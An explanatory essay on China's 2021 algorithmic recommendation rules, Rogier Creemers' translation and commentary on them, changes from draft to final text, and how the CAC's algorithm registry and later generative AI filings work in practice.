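# Rogier Creemers on China's algorithmic recommendation rules and algorithm registry

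## The rules and Creemers' part in explaining them

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions) are China's rules for the algorithms that determine what internet users see, what prices shoppers get and which orders delivery workers carry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released a draft on 27 August 2021, took comments until 26 September and approved a final version in November. The heads of the CAC and three other agencies signed the official text, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), on 31 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. In a statement quoted in a commentary on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank, the CAC said it acted because problems such as induced addiction were disturbing the spread of information, the market and social order, and threatening "ideological security", fairness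 and users' rights.

Rogier Creemers, an assistant professor of modern Chinese studies at Leiden University in the Netherlands, played a large part in introducing these rules to English-language readers. He trained in Sinology and international relations and holds a doctorate in law. His staff page, Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers*, also lists him as a co-founder of DigiChina, a joint initiative of Stanford University and the think tank New America that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. He translated the draft rules with Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Graham Webster of DigiChina. DigiChina published their version, *Translation* (2021), on the day the CAC released the Chinese text, along with *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), a set of comments by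 Creemers, Toner and the analyst Paul Triolo. When the final text came out, Creemers revised the translation to match it. The revised version, Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), appeared on 10 January 2022.

*China's draft algorithm regulations*, published by the IAPP, a trade association for privacy professionals, takes its expert views on the draft from Toner and Creemers. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, uses the DigiChina translation as its English text. AGORA comes from Toner's own centre at Georgetown, so this is not quite an outside endorsement. China Law Translate has produced a separate translation.

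### What counts as algorithmic recommendation

In an interview with Schoenmakers, a journalist in Shanghai, for *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (2021), Creemers used the music service Spotify as his example of a recommendation algorithm. Spotify compares a listener's history with those of people who played the same music, and suggests what else those people liked. It then adjusts its next suggestion according to whether the listener liked the last one. Advertising works in much the same way, but uses visits to product pages, time spent there and links clicked instead of songs played.

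The legal definition is a good deal wider than that. Article 2 covers any provider in mainland China that uses one of five types of algorithm to provide information to users:

- generating or synthesising, as when software writes a news item or makes an image;
- personalised recommendation, which is the Spotify case;
- ranking and selection, as in a list of trending topics;
- search filtering;
- dispatching and decision-making, as when a food delivery app assigns an order to a courier.

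The list ends with the words "and other such", so it is not exhaustive. In ordinary speech, only the second type, and perhaps the third, would count as recommendation. The fifth is the most surprising, because it puts a courier's work schedule under the same rules as a news feed. Although Article 21 mentions pricing and Article 2 does not, an algorithm that decides what a particular customer is charged fits most naturally under decision-making.

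A small change of wording may have helped here. The draft referred to providing "information content" to users, while the final text refers only to "information". The drafters dropped "content" in several other articles too. An instruction to collect noodles from a restaurant is easier to describe as information than as content, though the CAC may simply have been tidying its terms.

### The duties

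Most of the Provisions set out what providers must or must not do, and the largest group of rules concerns content. Under Article 6, providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for upbeat and politically acceptable material. They may not spread information that the law prohibits, and they must take measures against information that is harmful but not prohibited. Article 11 requires them to have a mechanism for manual intervention and to display material that fits mainstream values on front pages and main screens, in hot-search lists, in selected topics and in pop-up windows.

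Article 10 covers user tags, the labels a platform attaches to an account, such as "football" or "new parent", to predict what the person wants. A provider may not turn keywords for unlawful or harmful information into tags and use them to recommend content. A platform should therefore not automatically recommend more banned material to someone who looks for it.

Article 8 requires providers to check their models, data and results regularly, and bars them from building models that break the law or violate ethics, for instance by leading users into addiction or excessive consumption. In the comment for DigiChina, Toner asked how this could fit Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, whose algorithm serves one video after another to keep people watching. The final text leaves this unresolved, since it neither defines addiction nor limits viewing time.

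Article 13 deals with online news. A provider that offers it needs a permit, may not generate fake news, and may not pass on news from organisations outside a range that the state determines. The last rule bans even accurate reports if they come from an unapproved outlet.

Article 14 bans fake accounts and fake likes, comments and reshares. Creemers told Schoenmakers that large numbers of automated accounts can, for example, vote for a talent show contestant or raise a restaurant's rating on a review site. The article also forbids providers to hide information, over-recommend it, or manipulate hot-search lists and search results to influence public opinion or escape supervision. This is in tension with Article 11, which requires intervention in the same lists. Read together, the two articles require platforms to edit hot-search lists by hand to promote mainstream values, but forbid them to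 do so to steer opinion as they see fit.

The second group of duties protects users and workers. Providers must clearly tell users that an algorithm is in use and publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms (Article 16). They must offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn the recommendations off (Article 17). They must also let users choose or delete the tags attached to them, and provide an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on someone's rights and interests.

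How much control this gives users is open to doubt. Toner pointed out that explicit tags are a small part of how Douyin picks videos. Which clips a person watches, and for how long, matters at least as much, and nobody has a concise way to display that. Toner guessed that a user's only real option would be to turn personalisation off entirely, and that few people would want to. Creemers gave Schoenmakers a more generous account of the draft. He said a user should be able to switch the algorithm off unless the service needs it to function, and the company could not then refuse to serve that user. Neither version of the article contains that ban on refusing service. When a user opts out, the article requires only that the provider stop the recommendation service at once. Creemers may have been reading the draft together with the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), the general data protection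 statute that China adopted in the same month.

Article 18 bars providers from pushing material to minors that could lead them to imitate dangerous behaviour or pick up bad habits, and from using recommendation to get them addicted to the internet. Article 19 requires providers to offer older people services that suit their needs in travel, medical care and shopping, and to watch for fraud.

Article 20 requires companies that dispatch workers to protect those workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays, and to "establish and perfect" the algorithms that assign orders, calculate pay, set working time and give rewards. It sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum shift length or a minimum delivery time.

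Article 21 prohibits "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices and other terms based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits. It targets a practice nicknamed 大数据杀熟 in Chinese, which Creemers translated as "using big data to kill the mature". A platform estimates how much each customer is willing to pay and charges loyal customers more than newcomers for the same product, without the loyal customers being able to see the difference. Here again, much depends on an undefined word, "unreasonably", because reasonable price differences remain lawful.

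Article 15, the only article on competition, bars providers from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict other online services, obstruct their normal operation, or engage in monopolistic or improper competition. Articles 23 to 28 cover supervision and filing.

### From draft to final text

The draft had 30 articles and the final version has 35. Webster picks out five changes in a summary at the top of the translation by Toner and colleagues.

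One change concerns which agencies supervise. The draft left supervision to the CAC and its provincial offices. The final text adds the Ministry of Public Security, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications. Each supervises within its own field, while the CAC keeps "overall coordination". All four agencies issued the Provisions and share the power to interpret them. The labour ministry is not among them, which is curious given Article 20, although Article 3 allows for "other such relevant departments".

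Three of the other changes added the news permit and the ban on fake news in Article 13, the competition rule in Article 15, and the protection of the elderly in Article 19. Webster notes that the fake-news ban has a parallel in 2019 rules on online audio and video, and thinks the competition article probably reflects the arrival of the market regulator. The competition article was not wholly new, because draft Article 13 already prohibited manipulating rankings and search results for "self-preferencing" (a platform favouring its own products over those of others who sell through it) or improper competition. The final version no longer mentions self-preferencing by name, so anyone who objected to it would have to rely on Article 15's general words about monopoly and improper competition.

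The fifth change removed draft Article 10's ban on providers setting up "discriminatory or biased user tags". The final text addresses unequal treatment only through the pricing rule in Article 21 and a general commitment to fairness in Article 4. The draft would clearly have covered a tag that sorts people by sex or home province and affects which job advertisements they see, but such a tag is much harder to object to under the final text.

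Several smaller edits also affect what users can demand, though not all in the same direction. The draft let users revise their tags as well as choose or delete them, but the final text omits revision. The draft also gave users who believed that an algorithm had seriously affected their interests a right to require an explanation and a remedy. The final text replaces this right with a duty on the provider to explain and to "bear related liability according to the law". Article 12, on making search and ranking more transparent, changed from an obligation to an encouragement. The provision on workers improved somewhat, since the draft mentioned their rights and interests only in general and the final article names pay, rest and holidays.

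The renumbering can mislead anyone who reads Creemers' 2021 comments beside the law in force. Articles 1 to 12 kept their numbers, but draft Article 17 on workers and draft Article 18 on pricing, both of which he cited, are now Articles 20 and 21. He discussed several other provisions without giving their numbers.

| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake accounts and manipulated rankings | 13 | 14 |
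| Competition | 13 (in part) | 15 |
| Off switch, user tags, explanations | 15 | 17 |
| Workers under algorithmic dispatch | 17 | 20 |
| Price discrimination | 18 | 21 |
| Grading of algorithms | 19 | 23 |
| Filing | 20 | 24 |
| Main penalty clause | 27 | 31 |

### A low rank in Chinese law

China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services (2022)* (2022) classes the Provisions as departmental rules. NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* defines these as rules issued by departments with rulemaking power within the State Council, China's central government. They rank near the bottom of China's legal hierarchy. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* lists four levels, from highest to lowest: the constitution; laws passed by the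 national legislature or its standing committee; State Council administrative regulations, judicial interpretations and military regulations; and local legislation and departmental rules.

English titles do not reliably reflect this ranking. China Justice Observer's heading calls the Provisions "Regulations", while the DigiChina translation uses "Internet Information Service Management Rules" for a State Council regulation that outranks the Provisions.

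The Provisions rank below laws and administrative regulations, which take precedence under Article 2 wherever they provide otherwise. Article 13 of the penalties statute, in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalties* (2021), also gives departmental rules only limited room to set penalties of their own, which is why Creemers paid so much attention to the small size of the fines.

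Article 1 bases the Provisions on three laws (the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL) and on the State Council regulation, which has been in force since 2000. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reported in July 2026 that this regulation is being revised. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the new draft has a section on AI services that also covers algorithmic recommendation. Part of what the Provisions now regulate may therefore move into the higher-ranking State Council regulation.

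## What Creemers said the 2021 draft was for

Creemers explained the draft at length twice in three weeks, in his comment for DigiChina on the day of its release and in the interview with Schoenmakers, which the China Media Project ran on 17 September 2021. He kept close to the text in the comment and talked more about motives in the interview. Across the two, he said the rules were meant to give the Party more control over what recommendation systems show people, protect consumers and workers from the companies that run those systems, and make clear to the companies that they would no longer get special treatment.

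### Control of what people see

In the DigiChina comment, Creemers described two familiar parts of China's online content control: censorship, which removes information from public view, and propaganda, which is content that officials control. The draft went further by addressing how platforms present and prioritise content. He thought the abundance of information had made this necessary. When people got their news from a few newspapers and channels, officials could largely control what people saw by controlling what those outlets carried. A feed draws on millions of items, nearly all of them permitted, and shows each user very few, so an official article can be available and still reach almost nobody. Vincent Brussee, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, similarly argues in China Observers' *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem* that deleting content leaves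 a gap, which the Party needs algorithms to fill with content it prefers.

Schoenmakers asked whether the rules would make it easier for officials to have Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, push a particular article. Creemers said they wouldn't make it much easier, because it was already fairly easy. Propaganda authorities, and sometimes public security organs, had long told media organisations how to handle a topic and which content to prioritise, often by phone. The new element was "a clear and non-negotiable process" with a legal basis. The Party under Xi Jinping wants to govern through law, but Creemers added that this is not meant to constrain the state. He saw the motives as centralisation, discipline within the bureaucracy, some transparency, and populism.

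The text clearly provides the legal basis, but the process is hard to find in it. Article 11 requires manual intervention in favour of mainstream values, but it does not specify which officials may ask for a story to go on the front page, in what form they must ask, or whether the platform may object. Officials could therefore continue to make these requests by phone much as before, though they could now cite a legal provision.

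In the comment, Creemers also overstated how new this was, writing that the CAC's rules had not explicitly addressed this side of content control before. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since March 2020, already did. Article 12 required platforms with personalised recommendation to build models that respect the official content categories, and to provide for human intervention. Article 11 listed where approved material should appear, from hot searches to the recommendation areas of shopping sites. When the CAC released the draft of the 2019 rules, the South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'* described a new strategy of using algorithms to extend the reach of propaganda. The 2021 draft did tighten the duty by obliging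 platforms to display approved material, which the 2019 rules had only encouraged. Creemers was more accurate in the interview, where he called the draft the first comprehensive regulation of algorithms and said there had been rules before.

Creemers thought that, as well as politics, the rules reflected what he called the Party's paternalistic stance on the morality of online services, which he considered largely absent in Europe and the United States. Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market* (2025), give an example from before the Provisions. In 2016 a news agency ran a headline announcing that China would be an unrivalled cyber power by 2050. Although the headline was flattering to China, Beijing's municipal internet regulator penalised the agency, because Chinese content rules treat exaggerated headlines as "undesirable", along with gore and vulgarity.

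### Consumers and workers

A platform can earn more by charging customers different prices without their knowledge. Suppose a newcomer and a regular customer look at the same hotel room in the same app, and the platform estimates from their histories that the newcomer will pay at most 300 yuan and the regular 400. With a single price, the platform does best at 300 yuan, which brings in 600, because at 400 it would lose the newcomer. If it shows the newcomer 300 and the regular 400, it takes in 700. The extra 100 yuan comes from the regular customer, who sees only one price and has no reason to suspect another.

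Creemers stressed this lack of transparency when he described the practice to Schoenmakers. In the DigiChina forum, Triolo added that customers with expensive phones also paid more. Yet the platform in the example could get the same 700 yuan by listing the room at 400 yuan and giving new customers a 100-yuan voucher, which many people would consider fair. Whether this pricing would count as "unreasonable" is unclear.

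Creemers told Schoenmakers that social media companies in the West keep people engaged with increasingly extreme content, which can draw them down a political rabbit hole. In China, the government's bigger concern about addiction was the "consumer rabbit hole". The government wants households to spend more but fears a build-up of debt, and Alibaba and Tencent earn money both from selling things and from lending people the money to buy them. According to Creemers, Chinese officials had looked at the United States and concluded that a little consumer credit is useful but a lot destabilises the economy.

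The draft does not mention debt, so that part of Creemers's explanation is his inference. Article 8 in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) prohibits models that lead users to "addiction or high-value consumption". The final text has "excessive consumption" instead of "high-value consumption", which fits his explanation better because the same phone bought on credit may be excessive for one buyer and trivial for another.

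Creemers overstated the off-switch requirement when he told Schoenmakers that news apps would have to offer pages without algorithms. Article 17 lets a provider offer a non-personalised option instead of an off switch, so a news app could still use an algorithm to rank stories by popularity. The ban on refusing service that he read into the draft probably came from Article 16 of the PIPL, which bars companies from turning away people who withhold consent to the use of their data, unless the service needs the data.

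He also said that a "2019 consumer protection law" already required an off switch wherever an online service relied on automated decisions. He almost certainly meant the E-Commerce Law, which was adopted in August 2018 and took effect on 1 January 2019, according to NPC Observer's *E-Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018). CGTN's *China's first e-commerce law offers consumers more protection* presented it as a consumer measure. The law is much narrower than he suggested. Article 18 of the *E-Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China* requires a non-personalised option only for search results for goods and services, and Article 2 excludes news, video and other content services. In 2019 it therefore protected shoppers on Alibaba's Taobao but not viewers on Douyin. For feeds, the closer precedent is Article 24 of the PIPL, reproduced in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal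 Information*. It requires companies that use automated decisions for marketing or to push information to offer either a non-personalised option or an easy way to refuse. It also bans unreasonable price differences, as Creemers noted in the comment.

Toner was less concerned with where these rights came from than with whether companies could deliver them. Toner also wrote in the DigiChina forum that a right to an explanation would be hard to enforce because the techniques for explaining algorithms were immature. Europeans had already argued for years over a similar right under the EU's data protection law. TikTok let users download everything it held on them, but in practice they got a spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and watch times. An option to turn off personalisation proved easier to provide. After the CAC published the final rules, a commentator on the CSIS website found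 and tried this option in the settings of both Taobao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. That fits Toner's expectation that turning personalisation off would be the main practical remedy, though it does not show how many people use it.

Creemers said little about workers. He told Schoenmakers that parcel and food delivery companies use algorithms to monitor people and squeeze more work out of them, as in Amazon's warehouses, and that the government did not want this. He connected the dispatch rule with Xi's move away from growth at any cost towards a broader concern for people's welfare, including delivery drivers'.

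### Discipline for platform companies

Creemers told Schoenmakers that the draft was also a signal to the big internet firms that their days as largely unregulated monopolies or oligopolies were over and that Beijing would treat them like any other company. He placed this in a wider campaign that he called "The Great Rectification". He compared it to the Supreme People's Court's statement on "996" schedules, under which people work from nine to nine, six days a week. In his paraphrase, the court said that such hours had always been illegal and that it would now come down hard on them. In his view, the algorithm rules likewise had both a substantive and a "performative" element.

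He thought the message was also for companies outside the technology sector. Airlines vary their prices and McDonald's delivers food, so they might have to show that they were not breaking the rules. In his view, a government that wants to regulate almost anything, from labour conditions to food safety, now ends up regulating technology.

To explain why regulators waited until 2021, Creemers cited Chinese contacts who had told him three or four years earlier that the government was afraid of stifling a young industry. It would step in once the companies were rich and robust enough to withstand regulation, and by then it would also know what it wanted to regulate. He also pointed to ordinary bureaucratic motives. When one ministry acts, the others do not want to look idle, and a regulator that takes on a prominent problem can hope for more staff, money and prestige. The central bank was worried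 about unregulated money creation through Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial, while the CAC was looking at the data that smart cars collect.

Triolo gave a less orderly account in the DigiChina forum. He said Alibaba, Tencent and others had expanded into one business after another, largely unregulated, and competed so aggressively that they helped provoke a backlash. Regulators had not considered recommendation algorithms when they worked out the basic rules for the internet around 2016, and were now catching up. On this account, the delay looks more like an oversight than a plan. But Creemers' contacts described the plan to him before the campaign began, so they were not inventing an excuse afterwards. Creemers allowed that the timing might owe as much to circumstances as to central direction.

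A Council on Foreign Relations analysis goes further than either Creemers or Triolo and treats the algorithm rules as the latest step in China's antitrust campaign. That reading fits the final text, which has a separate article on competition, better than the draft the two were discussing.

### Rules of purpose and rules of principle

Creemers explained why the draft binds companies but not the government by contrasting European and Chinese rules. In Europe, he told Schoenmakers, privacy is a fundamental right that a resident holds against everyone, including neighbours, companies and the government. He called this a rule of principle. Chinese rules, he said, are nearly always "rules of purpose". They try to achieve a particular outcome, apply to those whose conduct matters for it, and tend to micromanage. The draft's purpose was to make the digital economy work better, in response to public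 demand. Rules of purpose are also easier to change, because a government can say that a practice was harmless when a company had 100 million users but is a problem now that it has a billion, without having to explain why a principle has changed.

This flexibility leaves citizens with few legal claims against the state. In the DigiChina comment, Creemers wrote that the draft, like other recent legislation including the PIPL, strengthened the rights of consumers and employees but was written to avoid creating strong enforceable rights against the authorities. When Schoenmakers asked whether anything restricted the government's own use of algorithms, for example in facial recognition, Creemers said that these rules did not, though some mostly regional limits existed elsewhere.

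The text supports his account, although it does not expressly exempt government. Article 2 limits the rules to internet information services, so they do not cover an algorithm that a welfare office uses to select claimants for inspection. The draft's main protection for users against officials is Article 25, which requires inspectors to keep confidential any personal information they come across. National legislation did not fill the gap either. Wang reports in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that no national law in China defines automated administrative decisions.

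In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a policy history for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2024) reaches the same conclusion. Sheehan also reports that during the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms, which may have been a model for China's registry. New York's directory lists the algorithms that public agencies use, while China's registry covers those of private companies.

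Still, a gap in one set of rules is weak evidence about a whole legal system. The EU's Digital Services Act also regulates online services, and nobody would expect it to govern the police. The contrast depends on the wider legal system behind the rules, so Creemers' point about constitutional rights is the stronger one.

It also explains how he could say that the EU's plans, especially in consumer protection, were "not far removed" from China's. He told Schoenmakers that both faced the same problem and that there are only so many solutions. Bundtzen (2022), in *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, finds a similar overlap with the Digital Services Act in user control, transparency and safer design, but trusts it much less. Bundtzen argues that China has hijacked the language of digital governance to cement its control of online discourse, and that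 users can choose only within the limits of what the Party considers positive. This is partly right, since a user who turns personalisation off still gets the front page that Article 11 prescribes. The objection is much weaker against the rule on prices, which benefits customers without affecting the Party's message. Within a week of the draft's release, Fortune (2021) had noted that consumers were getting more control and that regulators were taking more power for themselves.

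### Which aim came first

Creemers listed the aims without ranking them very firmly, but Sheehan ranks them by tracing the rules to a dispute over Toutiao. ByteDance launched the app in 2012, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the algorithm merely matched people with what interested them, that the company should not try to instil values, and that it did not need an editor-in-chief. Within days the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all the more. In September 2017 its website published criticism of recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, over vulgar content, "information cocoons" that shut out other viewpoints, and copyright.

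In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its default social news channel with one named after Xi's "new era". In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. Some of the complaints were reasonable, since Toutiao had carried dubious medical advertisements, but Sheehan thinks the main issue was who decided what people read. The Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story in a newspaper or on a website, but Toutiao let an algorithm choose the stories. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on its list of things to regulate. Regulators appear to have added the provisions on users' rights and business practices as the project went on.

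This history supports what Creemers said about prioritisation and shows where that priority came from. It fits less well with his remark that the purpose was to make the digital economy work better, because Sheehan says the central goal concerned how content is promoted and spread online. The history also only partly supports the account of regulators waiting for companies to mature. Sheehan agrees that the CAC left much to self-regulation until 2019, but officials did not wait when a company challenged the Party's control of the news.

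Others rank the aims as Sheehan does. Jian Xu (2024) of Deakin University argues in *Opening the 'black box' of algorithms* that regulators are most concerned about the ideological and political effects of algorithms, and notes, as Creemers did, that the demand for transparency does not extend to government. Brussee starts from Xi's 2019 call to steer algorithms with "mainstream values", but adds that not all of the rules are political, mentioning the protection of minors. China's top propaganda bodies also wanted algorithms to play a smaller role in distributing content, Qu reported in *China's top propaganda agencies want to limit the role of algorithms*. These accounts are consistent with Creemers' list of aims, but not with the fairly even weight he gave them.

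Chen and Xu disagree, complaining that English-language scholarship explains everything China does by the regime's wish to survive and ignores whatever does not fit. They cite the rules on pricing and unfair competition as responses to social and commercial pressure. Their warning is fair, but a rule can address a public complaint without having been the reason for the project.

The couriers are the best evidence for their side and for Creemers'. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces the dispatch rule to an investigation that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. Meituan and Ele.me, which held almost 98 per cent of the food delivery market, set such tight deadlines that couriers sped and ran red lights to avoid fines. The investigation drew more than three million views on the social network Weibo within a month, and state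 media joined in the criticism. Meituan offered eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers agree to wait five minutes longer, which many saw as passing the problem on to the customer. In July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" for deliveries, and a month later the CAC included the dispatch rule in the draft. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* investigation was the reason.

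So at least one of the social aims came from outside the Party's concern with content, much as Creemers' remark about populism would suggest. He did not mention that police detained couriers who tried to organise strikes. Nothing in the dispatch article would have helped those couriers.

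## Filing, grading and fines in practice

In his comment for DigiChina, Creemers said the draft's system for supervising these duties would classify algorithms by type of application and level of impact, much as China already did for computer networks under its Multi-Level Protection System and was about to do for data. Companies would also have to register with the CAC or its provincial offices any algorithms that could affect public opinion.

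### Grading

The Multi-Level Protection System is the Ministry of Public Security's scheme for securing computer networks. Operators place each of their systems on one of five levels, according to the harm a breach or failure would cause. The levels range from harm only to the interests of particular people or organisations at level one to exceptionally grave damage to national security at level five. Higher levels have stricter security requirements, and operators must file any system at level two or above with the police. The Data Security Law, which took effect on 1 September 2021, similarly requires more protection for data whose leak or misuse would do more harm.

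Article 23 of the Provisions applies this idea to algorithms. It requires the CAC and the other agencies to manage providers by grade and category, using five factors: the service's capacity to shape opinion or mobilise people, the kind of content, the number of users, the importance of the data, and how far the algorithm interferes in what users do. Creemers' comparison is apt, but the network scheme is based on what would happen if a system broke down or somebody attacked it, whereas Article 23 is mostly about the influence an algorithm has when it works as intended.

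The article does not specify how many grades there are, what separates them, or what a provider in a high grade must do. Only the first factor has a definite consequence in the text, since Articles 24 and 27 require filing and a security assessment from services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". This test is evidently broader in practice than it sounds, because the registry has a category for dispatch algorithms, while a literal reading could exempt a delivery app with hundreds of millions of users. The grading was still unfinished in August 2024, when the head of the CAC promised better standards for classification and grading, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise.

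Creemers wrote that the draft tried to "pierce the corporate veil". He seems to have meant this loosely, that regulators would look inside companies and examine individual algorithms. In company law, the phrase refers to a court making a company's owners liable for its debts, which nothing in the Provisions does.

Creemers wrote this a year before the CAC published any filings. In DigiChina's April 2023 forum, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, he said the draft rules on generative AI echoed the CAC's earlier rules on prohibited content, liability and security. Sheehan discussed the filing system there, but Creemers did not mention it. There is no known later comment by him on the registry, so the evidence on how it works comes from other people.

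### How a provider files

If a company launches a short-video app that requires filing, Article 24, as translated by Toner and colleagues, gives it ten working days from the launch to submit its details through the CAC's online system. It must provide its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public.

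The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to decide. It must accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry (Article 25), or refuse an incomplete one and explain why. The app could therefore run for about eight weeks without a number. The company must then display the number clearly in the app, with a link to the published entry (Article 26). It must report changes to the filed information within ten working days, and cancel the filing within 20 if it closes the service.

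Article 24 therefore describes a check for completeness after launch. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) call filing a form of pre-market approval. That doesn't fit Article 24, but practice has moved in that direction, because some app stores now require a filing number before they list a new app. Even so, Pi and colleagues describe the review of ordinary algorithm filings as a procedural check. In 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers with experience of the process and likewise found it relatively easy and largely a formality.

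Article 27 requires providers that must file to carry out a security assessment as well. Under Article 28, the CAC and the other agencies carry out their own assessments of algorithms, suggest corrections and set a deadline for making them. Companies must keep network records and give inspectors the technical and data support they need. Article 28 comes closest to what Creemers seems to have meant by piercing the veil, because it does not limit inspectors to the documents a company has filed.

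Under Article 33, a company that obtains its filing by submitting false material or hiding relevant facts loses the filing and receives a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, it must also suspend information updates and pay a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Failure to file falls under Article 31, the general penalty clause, which has the same maximum fine.

### What the filings contain

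The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found that the public entries were usually a single page with six short answers and almost no meaningful detail.

Their example is Weibo's "hot search" feature, which ranks topics by popularity. The filing gives a formula for a topic's score:

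score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

In an invented example, one topic has popularity scores of 50, 30 and 20 and an interaction coefficient of 1.2, for a total of 120. Another has scores of 60, 40 and 30 but a coefficient of only 0.9, for a total of 117. The first topic ranks higher even though it is less popular on all three measures. The formula therefore shows that interaction can outweigh volume, but not how Weibo measures any of these quantities or over what period. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed the formula.

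The formula also has no term for the manual intervention that Article 11 requires, so no one could use it to find out whether officials had moved a topic up or down.

The CAC collects much more than it publishes, as Sheehan and Du discovered from screenshots in the filing system's user manual. Companies must name every open-source and self-built data set they used to train the model and give its source. They must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload their security self-assessment, which the public cannot see. Sheehan and Du saw no sign in the manual that the government would gain direct access to the algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed it would. Other reporting supported Sheehan and Du's finding.

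In 2022 outsiders could not tell what the self-assessment covered. Pi and colleagues later compared the CAC's templates, which differ by type of algorithm. All cover risk reduction and users' rights. Recommendation, search and ranking algorithms also need safeguards for diversity of content, while dispatch algorithms need an evaluation of their decisions. Companies must report monthly active users, personalisation controls and protections for young people. They must also name the person responsible for the algorithm and prove that this person is an employee.

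These documents are good evidence of what regulators ask for, but little evidence of how much control they gain. Pi and colleagues could not observe whether officials verify the answers or have the capacity to do so. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain things to the CAC. Officials who need that kind of help to follow an algorithm are unlikely to spot a misleading self-assessment, though the CAC may have hired more experts since then.

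There is firmer evidence that the registry offers the public limited transparency. The CAC releases the entries in batches of Word documents that users cannot search as a single database. People can find out that an algorithm exists, who runs it and what the company says it is for, but they cannot check the company's description.

More disclosure would not necessarily solve this. Britain's register of public-sector algorithms publishes far more detail in a searchable database, but no regulator reviews the entries and there are no penalties. Pi and colleagues looked at its 2022 entry for a police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse. According to the entry, an impact assessment was supposed to be provided before the tool went into use. By 2025 the police had still not added one, and readers could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold.

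### The registry since generative AI

Sheehan and Du thought the registry would give the CAC a framework for demanding more information later. The CAC has since extended it, mainly to generative AI. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning artificially generated text, images, audio and video, took effect in January 2023. Both companies that offer such services and those that supply the technology must file. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for consumer products and once for business products. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, refer providers to the filing procedure in the Provisions. In December 2025 the CAC included a registration requirement in draft rules for AI services that imitate human interaction.

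Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,234 deep synthesis filings in April 2025. By November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries of all types from 3,787 organisations. About 87 per cent were for generative AI, which leaves roughly 740 for recommendation, search, filtering, ranking and dispatch algorithms combined. The algorithms Creemers was discussing in 2021 have become a small minority in the registry that the Provisions created.

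Local governments also reward companies for filing, so fear of punishment does not explain all of this growth. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to register one. Qian reports in *China's AI Landscape* that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for filing AI models from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The number of filings is therefore a poor measure of innovation or compliance.

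Qian also found that the records cover model families and mostly omit new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, share one entry. Only a few developers refiled when they updated a model, despite the ten-day deadline for reporting changes. The records also leave out systems that companies use only internally.

Many generative AI services also have to complete a separate filing that is easy to confuse with the algorithm registry. Bit Wise describes this filing as much more demanding. The company gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts before launch, and may have to adjust its model several times until officials are satisfied. It also submits a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and its rules for labelling training data.

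| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Recommendation, search, filtering, ranking, dispatch and generative algorithms | Generative AI services open to the public |
| When | Within ten working days after launch, according to Article 24 | Before launch |
| What officials check | Mainly the papers | The papers and the model's behaviour |
| Where the results appear | The algorithm registry's website | Provincial announcements, which the CAC compiles |
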